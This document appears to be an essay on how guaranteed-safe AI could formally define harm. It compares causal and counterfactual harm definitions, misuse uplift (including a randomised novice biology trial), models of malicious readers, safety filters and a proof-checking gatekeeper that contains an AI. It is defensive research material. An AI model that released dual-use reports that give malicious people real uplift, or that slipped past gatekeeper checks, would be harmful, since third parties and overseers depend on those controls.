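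Suppose instead that the intruder asks both systems at the outset, and both send him the report. Halpern has an analogous example in which lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Under his definition, neither is a cause by itself, although the two together are. Similarly, neither company's release would by itself be a cause of the damage. But adding variables for the mechanism can change this. If the model includes a variable for which copy the intruder used, and he would have used the other one only if that copy had been missing, then the release of the copy he used is a cause by itself, even though the two copies are identical.

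### From causes to harm

Causing a bad outcome and harming someone aren't quite the same thing. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, combine Halpern's definition of causation with a *default utility*, a level of welfare against which to judge what happened. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms a person if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

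- H1: The value of o is below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′.

The event *strictly* harms the person if it also meets condition H3, which requires that the alternative x′, with nothing held fixed, would have led to an outcome at least as good as o.

The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default plausibly includes the tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default doesn't include one, so the customer has done no harm, even though the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and offer no general method for choosing the default.

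For the second utility, the natural default is that its plant keeps running, which has a value of 1. The actual value is 0, and the release is an actual cause of the shortfall in all three cases, so it harms the utility in all three. The harm is strict even in the second-supplier case, where withholding the report would have left the utility just as badly off, because H3 excludes only alternatives that would have been worse.

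The definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix uses the same default and contrast between outcomes, but replaces actual causation with the but-for test. Under this definition, the release in the second-supplier case harms nobody. A verifier would therefore reach opposite conclusions about this case using the appendix's definition and the one it draws on, even though Halpern co-wrote both papers. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition "just a starting point".

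#### Preventing something worse

The verdict can also change when there is more than one victim. In the week-later case, withholding the report would have left both utilities with the flaw, and the intruder could have shut down both a week later. Releasing the report gives an average value of 0.5 across the two companies, because one plant runs all year and the other doesn't run at all. Withholding it gives about 0.02. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the release still harms the two companies taken together, because withholding the report would have given 1 if we hold fixed that no later attack happened. But the release doesn't strictly harm them, because withholding the report would actually have led to a lower value.

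Beckers and colleagues analyse a self-driving car in the same position. The car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary vehicle and injured him more severely. The manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. He wants to add the alert to the formal model as a third option. If it would have worked, the car did strictly harm him.

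A utility could apply Bob's argument to the report. If the system could have sent the report only to companies that run the software, and those companies would have repaired it within the week, then a general release strictly harmed them. A verifier would catch this only if someone had included the option of a limited release in the model.

#### When every option harms someone

Withholding the report can also count as harm. In the week-later case, the first utility loses its plant unless the system releases the report. The outcome's value to that utility is below the default, and withholding the report is a but-for cause of the difference. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, withholding the report harms the first utility and releasing it harms the second, so no system can satisfy "never harm anyone" in this case.

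The first utility's default has to be high enough for the intruder's attack to count as harm, and at that level the silence counts as harm too. The default therefore can't be lowered enough to excuse the silence, even on the grounds that no company is entitled to free reports from an AI system. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) make this objection in *Counterfactual harm* with an example. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The definition implies that Alice harmed Bob, although it seems more natural to say she failed to benefit him.

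### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues use a default *action* instead of a default level of welfare. If an agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h = E[max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}],

where U is the value of an outcome to the person affected, y* is the outcome that would have followed from the default action, and E is the average over whatever remains uncertain about y*. The maximum ensures that h counts only losses.

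If the default action is to withhold the report, the harm to the second utility from releasing it is 1 in the no-alternative case, about 0.02 in the week-later case, and 0 in the second-supplier case. Withholding the report never counts as harming anyone, because an action can't be worse than itself. This ensures that at least one option is harmless, but only because silence was chosen as the default. If the developer instead treats answering permitted questions as the default, releasing the report never counts as harming anyone.

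Beckers and colleagues criticise default actions on similar grounds. In their example, a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that "was the patient harmed by the treatment?" is implicitly a comparison with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default for this question. They think questions about harm are ambiguous until someone specifies the comparison. That seems right, but it means a developer has to choose the comparison before a verifier can prove anything about harm.

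The two approaches also give very different measures of harm in the week-later case. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to measure how much harm occurred. As Richens and colleagues present the measure, it compares what happened with the most favourable alternative the definition allows, capped at the default. For the second utility, that alternative is a world without the later attack, so the harm is 1 rather than 0.02. The measure attributes the whole year's loss to the system, although withholding the report would have given the utility only one more week.

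Preemption is a problem for any measure that compares total outcomes. Richens and colleagues deal with it by letting the user exclude some causal paths. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Alice's *total* harm to Bob is zero. To find her *direct* harm, they block the path from Alice's action through Eve's by holding Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was. The direct harm is then Bob's full loss. Blocking the path through the second supplier would likewise give a harm of 1 in the second-supplier case.

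They don't think one should always freeze facts in this way, and their objection is a good one. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we freeze the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier. But nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. A verifier that forbids the release in the second-supplier case may be making the same mistake, since it deprives the first utility of its report without protecting the second.

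The following table gives the verdicts on releasing the report under three assumptions: the default is a running plant or a withheld report, each outcome includes its date, and the model includes the second supplier as a separate variable.

| Definition | No alternative | A week later | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Halpern | cause | cause | cause |
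| Beckers and colleagues | harm | harm | harm |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, appendix | harm | harm | no harm |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues, blocking the path through the second supplier or the later attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All of these are judgements about a past event in a known context. A verifier has to decide before the release, when it is unknown which intruder, if any, is involved. It could require that the release cause no harm in any context the world model allows. Those contexts will usually include a malicious reader with no alternative, and under every definition in the table the release causes the harm he does, so this requirement forbids almost every dual-use output.

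A less drastic option, from Richens and colleagues, is to calculate the *expected* harm of an action before taking it. Suppose 10% of potential intruders have no alternative, 40% would find the flaw a week later, and 50% have a second supplier. If an intruder receives the report, the expected total harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.11. More than 90% of that comes from the intruders who have no alternative. A developer could set a limit on this number if they knew the real percentages, but nobody does.

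### The free choice of another person

These models represent the intruder with an equation, like any other cause. If he receives the report, the plant goes down, much as a forest burns if lightning strikes it. Many lawyers and philosophers think this leaves out the most important fact, that he chose to bring the plant down.

The classic statement of this view is *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that ordinary people and courts don't treat every but-for condition as a cause. When someone freely and deliberately brings about harm, knowing what he is doing, we normally trace the harm back to his act and no further. Whoever gave him the opportunity may have done something wrong, but didn't cause the harm. Lawyers call his act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that breaks the chain of causation.

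The House of Lords applied this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject himself.

This view has a lot in its favor. Without some limit like this, the causes of the attack would include the programmer who introduced the flaw, the manager who postponed the repair, and whoever taught the intruder to use a computer, because the plant would still be running if any one of them had acted differently. The view also distinguishes doing harm from making it possible. Without that distinction, nobody could sell kitchen knives or teach chemistry, because their customers' or students' crimes would count as their own.

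On this view, an intervening act breaks the causal chain only if the person understands what he is doing. A false or misleading report might leave him uninformed, and some of the responsibility could then return to the system. When a guaranteed-safe AI gives him a report that is honest, complete and proven correct, he is fully informed, so this view places responsibility for the harm more firmly on him.

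Now suppose a developer writes this view into the specification, so that the system "causes" harm only when no free, deliberate and informed act comes between its output and the damage. Every catastrophe that someone knowingly chooses to bring about with the system's outputs then satisfies the specification. The verifier doesn't need to read the output or consult a world model to prove this, because it follows from the definition. A system that answered every question a poisoner asked would comply perfectly. (Someone who blunders into a disaster while trying to do something else is a harder case, since he didn't choose the harm.)

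The mathematics can produce the same result. To measure how harmful an action is in itself, Richens and colleagues include only the causal paths that don't run through other agents' actions. For a robbery, this excludes irrelevant facts about what another thief would have done. For the flaw report, it would exclude all the damage, because the only path from the report to the damage runs through the intruder. The measured harm is 0 in all three cases. Richens and colleagues don't recommend this as a general safety rule, and in some of their examples they insist on total harm. But a developer who assumed that "direct harm" was the right thing to limit would get a proof of safety that ignores the damage done by the intruder.

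#### Foreseeability and assistance

Courts sometimes hold a person liable for harm that someone else chose to do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some valuables. The thief chose freely, but the decorator still had to pay, because the reason for locking the door was to guard against thieves. If a person has a duty to prevent a certain kind of wrongdoing, it is not much of an excuse that someone else did it. Hart and Honoré recognised such cases as a separate basis of responsibility.

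One could say the same about AI developers. If they write a safety specification partly because malicious people will use the system, it makes little sense for the specification to ignore those people. This is a convincing argument about what developers owe to others, but it is harder to turn into a rule for individual outputs. A rule against any report that somebody somewhere will foreseeably misuse would forbid nearly every dual-use output. A rule that applies only when the system has some reason to suspect the particular recipient would not stop a careful intruder who gives it no such reason.

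The law of complicity is another way around the intervening act, because it doesn't require the helper to have caused the crime. Someone who knowingly hands a burglar a ladder can be guilty as an accomplice even if the burglar could have borrowed one next door. This is attractive in the second-supplier case, where every supplier can avoid blame under the but-for test by pointing to another. But an accomplice's guilt depends largely on what they knew, so a specification based on complicity would need to establish what the system knew about the recipient. It would then have the same problem as the rule against advice the system "believes" to be harmful.

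It seems better to leave blame out of a safety specification. The intruder is responsible for the attack, and a court may well be right to hold nobody else responsible, but that doesn't settle how much more likely the attack became because the system released the report.

### Uplift

Uplift is a version of the but-for test that researchers can measure. Let p₁ be a person's chance of achieving a harmful result with the output, and p₀ their chance without it. Their uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀, though researchers often report it as the ratio p₁/p₀. The difference is large in the no-alternative case and zero in the second-supplier case. In the week-later case, it depends on the intruder's deadline. The output doesn't raise his chance of success if he has a month, but raises it greatly if he has three days.

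The measure also depends on the choice of comparison. In Anthropic's safety levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise them, the third level covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with *non-AI* baselines, such as search engines and textbooks. This prevents companies from using each other's models as an excuse. If a company measured uplift against everything already on the market, including its competitors' models, it could find almost none for a system as dangerous as theirs.

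A ratio can also be misleading when the chances are small. Suppose a thousand people attempt something terrible, and five would succeed without help. An uplift of 1.4 would raise that to about seven. If each person's chance were one in a million, the same ratio would change very little.

#### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift in a laboratory is expensive, and most public studies have instead asked people to write plans or find information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest randomised trial of hands-on work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a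 known genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The participants received no protocols or technical instruction, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

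On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only participants who attended at least 90% of the sessions.

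So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. So the AI probably helped somewhat and probably didn't triple novices' chances on average, but the data are also compatible with it having slightly reduced them.

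Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages monitored. They also successfully grew cells about six days earlier on average, a real example of the kind of advantage the intruder has in the week-later case. A trial that counted only final successes would not have measured this advantage.

The models' weaknesses seem to have affected the results. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested wrong materials, so although participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more heavily didn't do better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced during the study that AI was helping them.

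#### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Their participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and the trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. But the participants had a legal, well-stocked laboratory, which a real attacker might lack. The models tested are also more than a year old. If unreliable answers were holding novices back, newer models that make fewer mistakes might help them considerably more, and so might a guaranteed-safe system that proved its answers correct.

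The trial also provides no evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. A skilled team might therefore gain much more from the same model than novices would, or it might gain less because it already knows most of what the model could provide.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own model and not a randomised trial, so it is hard to compare directly with the 2025 trial. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and different people. But it would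 be a mistake to cite the 2025 trial as evidence that current models give little uplift.

Even a perfect trial would measure only the net effect. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Both raise the survival rate to 80%. The first either cures patients or does nothing. The second cures more patients but kills the rest, and half of those it kills (10% of all patients) would have recovered on their own. Survival rates alone can't distinguish the two. Similarly, if a trial finds no uplift, the model might make no difference to anyone, or it might enable some people to succeed and mislead an equal number who would otherwise have succeeded. In the second case, some of the catastrophes that occur would not have happened without the model, even though the total is no higher.

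Averages cause a more serious problem for a specification that limits uplift. A specification might say that an output may raise recipients' chances of causing a catastrophe by at most one percentage point on average. An output would meet that limit even if, among 1,000 recipients, it took ten from no chance to certain success and did nothing for the other 990. To exclude such an output, the limit has to apply to each possible recipient, including the most capable and best equipped. Testing a sample of undergraduates cannot establish that an output stays within the limit for all of them.

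## How the people who receive an output enter the world model

Any guarantee about what happens after a release, including a limit on uplift, depends on what the recipients do. To check such a guarantee, the verifier needs a world model that covers people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and simple enough for people to understand, since a program that predicted people so well would amount to an AGI.

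The builders of a world model have three options. They can let the recipient do anything, assume that he keeps within certain limits, or assign probabilities to what he might do. Let B be the set of behaviours that the model allows the recipient. Let r(*y*, *b*) be the probability of a catastrophe if the system releases output *y* and the recipient behaves in way *b*. If the model assigns no probabilities to behaviours, the verifier has to prove that

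r(*y*, *b*) ≤ L for every *b* in B,

where L is the highest acceptable risk. If the model assigns each behaviour a probability p(*b*), the verifier only has to prove that the average risk is low enough:

Σ p(*b*) r(*y*, *b*) ≤ L.

A single dangerous member of B violates the condition on every behaviour. In the average, he counts only in proportion to his probability.

### Readers who might do anything

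Dalrymple and colleagues propose using *nondeterminism* to model human behaviour. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. This keeps the model easy to understand. An auditor can check the assumption that an operator may press any button at any time, but would struggle to check a neural network trained to predict operators.

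The resulting guarantee can be very strong. For example, engineers might prove that a plant's controller never opens two particular valves together, whatever the operator does. The proof covers both a tired operator and a saboteur without anyone having to study either of them. The proof assumes only that B contains everything a person could do at the controls, which is easy to defend if the controls are a dozen buttons.

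Someone who reads a report has many more options. A dual-use output has a harmful use by definition, and an unrestricted B contains a person with the skill, equipment and will to use it that way. The proof has to hold for that person too, so the verifier rejects the output if their chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds L. It therefore rejects almost every dual-use output, as the best sound rule in the two-worlds argument did, and adding a world model has not made the verifier more permissive.

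Taken literally, an unrestricted B includes someone who will attack a plant only if the system gives him a recipe for bread, and someone else who will attack only if the system refuses to give him one. The verifier would therefore have to reject both the recipe and the refusal.

To avoid this, the builders can model what people are able to do while assuming nothing about what they will choose to do. They also limit uplift, the risk that an output adds, instead of total risk, because some attackers might succeed without the system's help. The bread recipe then passes because it makes nobody better at attacking plants, but the report on the control software still fails because it helps the intruder.

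Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to combine rigorous models of engineered parts with weaker models of social behaviour. But someone then has to work out what the most capable reader could achieve with and without the report.

### Soundness without precision

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model need not match the world exactly, because a proof of safety needs a model that is *sound* but not necessarily *complete*. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it.

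Ammann's example is a guarantee that a particular virus cannot infect people. Researchers could check every protein that the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in, without having to predict how often a patient would cough. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

Her reply rebuts the claim that a guarantee would require a precise theory of human psychology. A model that lets readers choose anything cannot be wrong about their choices, and it requires no psychology. But a verifier using such a model will reject almost every dual-use output.

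Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in a comment under Ammann's article. He calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous (too loose to prove anything useful). This seems too sweeping, because engineers can prove useful things about a controller while allowing for its operator pressing any button. But he has a strong case about people who read reports.

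Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One suggested answer is to assume that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and to limit how much the AI can communicate. The person who suggested this admits that nobody knows the right number. Even if somebody did, the limit would protect readers from the AI but would not protect anyone from an intruder who already wants to attack.

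### Readers who keep within limits

If the verifier rejects too much when B is unrestricted, the builders can make B smaller. The risk is then guaranteed to be at most L only if recipients behave in one of the ways that B allows. If somebody does something else, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to what happened. Safety therefore depends on an assumption about people that the verifier does not prove.

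Some claims of this sort are well founded. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Even a hostile pilot can't get more thrust than his engines can produce.

Robot designers can rely on similar limits. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) surveys methods that automatically build a robot's controller from a formal specification. Some of these methods treat a nearby person as an adversary who makes the worst possible move. A robot can often remain safe against such a person because people can walk and reach only so fast, whatever they intend.

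Security engineers also make assumptions about what an adversary can do. Omohundro writes in a comment under Ammann's article that security requires a model of the adversary. If the adversary has only digital access to a device, proofs about its software are enough. If the adversary can tamper with the device physically, engineers need a model of the hardware and a proof that covers a class of such adversaries.

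These examples limit people's means but not their motives. A similar limit on readers would restrict what anyone could achieve with a correct explanation, but no known physical law sets such a limit. The builders could instead assume that no reader has a private laboratory, a team of experts, or any wish to do harm. Each assumption lets the verifier accept more outputs. The last is enough for the report on the control software to pass, but only because the world model then leaves out the intruder.

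#### Dietterich's objection

Ammann quotes an objection from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Dietterich argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance rather than chance. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar component fails. But to measure their ignorance perfectly, they would have to know how much they had left out of the model, and in an open world something can always turn up that nobody thought to include.

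This objection is most damaging when the world model limits what readers may do, because one kind of reader the builders didn't foresee is enough to defeat the guarantee. If the model allows every choice readers could make, none of their decisions can fall outside it, but an ability the builders didn't expect still could.

Ammann answers that engineers can specify which states of a particular system are acceptable, without having to define safety for the whole world. They can also keep a simple, trusted controller as a backup and run the advanced one only while the simple one could still return the system to safety. A monitor would compare what happens with what the model predicts, and switch the system to a more cautious mode if the two diverge.

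Those are good precautions for a power plant, but they do little once a report is public. Switching to a backup controller doesn't retract the report, and a monitor might not detect anything unusual until the attack had begun. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, but a reader can still act on the report after that period ends.

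They also answer doubts about world models more generally. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, it should be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is reasonable for an AI that acts by itself, but less convincing when a person carries out the plan, because the plan's success wouldn't show that anyone could have predicted what the person would do.

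### Verifying the AI and its user together

Bajcsy and Fisac, who work on robotics and control systems, propose analysing an AI and its user as a single system in which each responds to the other. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child might choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A safer answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

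They model the interaction as a game between the AI and a *virtual adversary*, an imaginary opponent who chooses the user's actions in order to cause a failure. Let z₀ be the AI's internal state at the start and zₜ its state at time t. The state represents what the AI has inferred from the interaction so far. The function ℓ measures how far that state is from failure and is negative if a failure may have occurred. The value of the game is

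V(z₀) = max_π min_σ min_t ℓ(zₜ),

where π is the AI's strategy and σ is the user's. If V(z₀) is zero or more, the AI has a strategy that avoids failure at every future time against every user strategy that the model allows.

Playing this strategy all the time would make the AI overcautious, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose a *safety filter*. The AI does its ordinary work as long as a fallback strategy could keep the interaction safe afterwards. Otherwise the filter replaces the AI's proposed action with a safe one. They state a theorem that if the interaction starts in a state from which the fallback can maintain safety, the filtered system never enters a state classed as a failure. The theorem applies to any user who stays within a "predictive action bound", the set of user actions the designers' model allows in each situation.

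This bound serves the same purpose as B. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI should maintain safety "for any conceivable human behavior", but they also let designers choose a narrower bound. They suggest it might exclude reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences. With that exclusion, the guarantee still covers the child with the metal bowl but not the intruder, who knows the consequences of his action.

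Removing the exclusion isn't enough to cover the intruder either. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of the user's critical needs, such as avoiding injury and financial ruin, and the intruder's needs may be satisfied while somebody else's plant shuts down. The definition of failure would also have to include harm to third parties. Bajcsy and Fisac's framework allows this, because some of its rules about failure can come from society as a whole.

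Suppose the builders make both changes, so that losing any plant counts as a failure and the adversary may take any action open to the real intruder. In the no-alternative case, where the intruder can't find the flaw himself, the filter blocks the report. If the AI can't tell the two askers apart, the filter also blocks the same report for the first utility.

In the week-later case, the intruder can find the flaw without help. V(z₀) is negative unless the AI has some other way to prevent the attack, such as warning every utility in time. If it is negative, the interaction doesn't start in a safe state, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

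The theorem also concerns failures as the AI represents them. Bajcsy and Fisac recognise that an AI can't always observe harm directly. An attack on a distant plant months after the conversation would be hard for it to detect. To be sure of catching such failures, the designers would have to treat the plant as possibly lost from the moment the AI released the report.

The framework can therefore represent a hostile user, but doing so leads to much the same refusals as unrestricted nondeterminism. The framework seems much more useful for preventing accidents to well-meaning users. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because the filter's learned components would be approximate. They warn that such assurances don't rule out very unlikely events with dramatic consequences, and a catastrophe caused by one reader in several million is one such event.

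#### Later work on human models

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built filters of this kind for AI agents and tested them in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They defined failure by its consequences, such as a collision or a bank balance too low to cover the user's living costs. Filters trained on these outcomes identified danger more accurately than filters trained on proxies such as labelled text, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

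The value function no longer includes the virtual adversary. It is calculated for the AI's best strategy, and the user's response is part of how the world changes from one state to the next. This is reasonable for a driver who wants to arrive safely. To cover an intruder, the builders would have to model his intentions and how likely he is to act on them.

Work on robots near people also relies on probabilities. The method in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) guarantees safety only with high probability, because people's movements can't be known in advance. The robot keeps a larger distance when the predictions are uncertain. It can adjust that distance later, but an AI system can't take back a report it has released.

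*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes guarantees for the AI's side of a conversation, since nobody can control what the human does. One rule tracks whether the AI drops a correct answer that the person had already considered. Another tracks whether the AI fails to supply the correct answer in the final round when the person has missed it. Tests with simulated users and people recruited online suggest that enforcing such rules improves people's decisions, but the rules would be just as helpful to an intruder looking for a correct answer.

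### Readers with probabilities attached

Builders can use probabilities to include the intruder in the world model without treating every reader as an intruder. In an example with invented figures, an AI system receives 10 million requests a year for a certain dual-use output, each from a different person. One requester in a million is malicious. A malicious requester has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the output and a 0.2% chance without it. The specification limits the risk from each output to one in a million.

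To find the average risk per output, multiply the share of malicious askers by their chance of success:

1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000.

The risk is one in 100 million, a hundredth of the limit, so the verifier accepts the output. But the system releases it 10 million times a year, so the expected number of catastrophes is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. Without the output, the ten malicious askers would cause an expected 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every fifty years. The system has made catastrophes five times as frequent while staying well within its limit. If ten malicious people ask each year and their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is about 63% with the output and 18% without it.

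Under nondeterminism, the same output fails because the worst asker is malicious and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, which is 10,000 times the limit. He would still have a 0.2% chance without the output, or 2,000 times the limit, so no decision could satisfy an absolute limit on this risk. If the specification limits only the increase in risk, the output still fails by a wide margin, because it raises his chance by 0.8 percentage points.

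Both verdicts are correct for their models. They differ because only the probabilistic model contains the claim that one asker in a million is malicious, and that number does not come from a proof. The following table shows what happens if the number is wrong.

| Share of askers who are malicious | Average risk per output | Expected catastrophes a year with the output | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
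| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 2 |

Every row meets the limit, even the one with ten catastrophes a year. A limit on each output is a poor way to control the total when there are many outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a better measure, the *societal risk curve*, which sets the acceptable yearly frequency of events of various sizes. Suppose the public will accept one additional catastrophe of this kind per thousand years. The output in the original example adds 0.08 a year, which is 80 times that rate.

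Under an annual limit, the guarantee depends on how many people ask as well as on who they are. The limit also has to cover every supplier, as a budget on answers does.

#### Estimating the share of malicious askers

Directly measuring the share of askers who are malicious would take a very large survey. If investigators vetted 3 million randomly chosen askers and found nobody malicious, they could be about 95% confident that the share was below one in a million. This assumes that they would recognise every malicious asker, although such people have good reason to hide their intentions.

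The share of malicious users can also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety figures for autonomous vehicles may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around them. Similarly, if malicious people learn that a system reliably answers dangerous questions, more of them may start to use it. An increase from ten malicious users a year to a hundred would barely change the total number of requests, but it would increase the expected number of catastrophes tenfold.

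A world model might reflect uncertainty about the share by specifying a range. The world model defined by Dalrymple and colleagues can do this because it returns a set of distributions, and the verifier then has to prove the limit for every distribution in the set. If the share could be anywhere between one in 10 million and one in 10,000, the guaranteed maximum is ten catastrophes a year. This is more cautious than using one estimate, but somebody still has to justify the upper end of the range. If the upper end is raised to 100%, the set includes a distribution in which the asker is certainly malicious, and the verdict is the same as when the asker is modelled nondeterministically.

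The calculation for a decade also assumed that attempts succeed or fail independently. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a related problem in software, where components such as detectors of personal information sometimes fail. The method computes an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent violates a policy, and the bound holds however the failures are correlated.

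In the example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year can't exceed the expected number of catastrophes, 0.1. If the ten malicious askers act independently, the chance is about 9.6%. If they belong to one group whose attempts all succeed or all fail together, there is a 1% chance of ten catastrophes and a 99% chance of none. The 10% bound holds in both cases, but it depends on the assumed number of malicious askers and their assumed chance of success.

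#### Ammann's limits on the approach

Ammann's concession about problems that depend on individual people's actions doesn't cover cases where something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. She doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety for it seems intractable. She expects it to work better for managing electrical grids, supply chains and research processes.

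A grid is easier because its operator can plan for total demand without understanding any particular household. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle at a certain moment. Nobody can say which households will do it, but the total will usually be within a few hundred of 100,000.

The malicious askers in the example don't average out in this way, because there are only ten of them a year and one success is a catastrophe. Most years would have no catastrophe, so several quiet years would provide little evidence that the true rate was acceptable.

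This concession is important because Ammann wants to make it safe to use AI that is more capable than the systems that could already help rogue actors cause large-scale harm. Even if such an AI were contained, a correct explanation from it could still be dangerous if given to the wrong person. When the output is a schedule for running a grid, by contrast, the relevant people are mostly the grid's customers. The operator can predict their total demand, and the schedule's effects don't depend on what one reader decides to do with it.

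## Gatekeepers: checking each output before it is released

A guarantee about a grid schedule or a flaw report prevents harm only if outputs without guarantees are blocked. In guaranteed-safe AI, a *gatekeeper* blocks them by releasing an AI system's output only after checking it against the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a core feature of the approach. The AI never acts on the world directly, because its outputs must first pass the verifier. Developers therefore need to be able to trust the check, but they don't need to trust or even understand the AI.

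### How an output gets through

Omohundro outlines the arrangement in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. With the preparation included, it has five steps:

1. People write a world model and a safety specification, and audit both.
2. Somebody gives the contained AI a task.
3. The AI proposes an output, together with a proof that the output meets the specification or a proven bound on the chance that it doesn't.
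4. A checker goes through the proof.
5. If the proof holds, the gatekeeper releases the output. If the proof is wrong or missing, nothing leaves.

The AI can do any computation in step 3. This is safe because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. They say a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code, so people need to understand those lines but not the AI or its proof.

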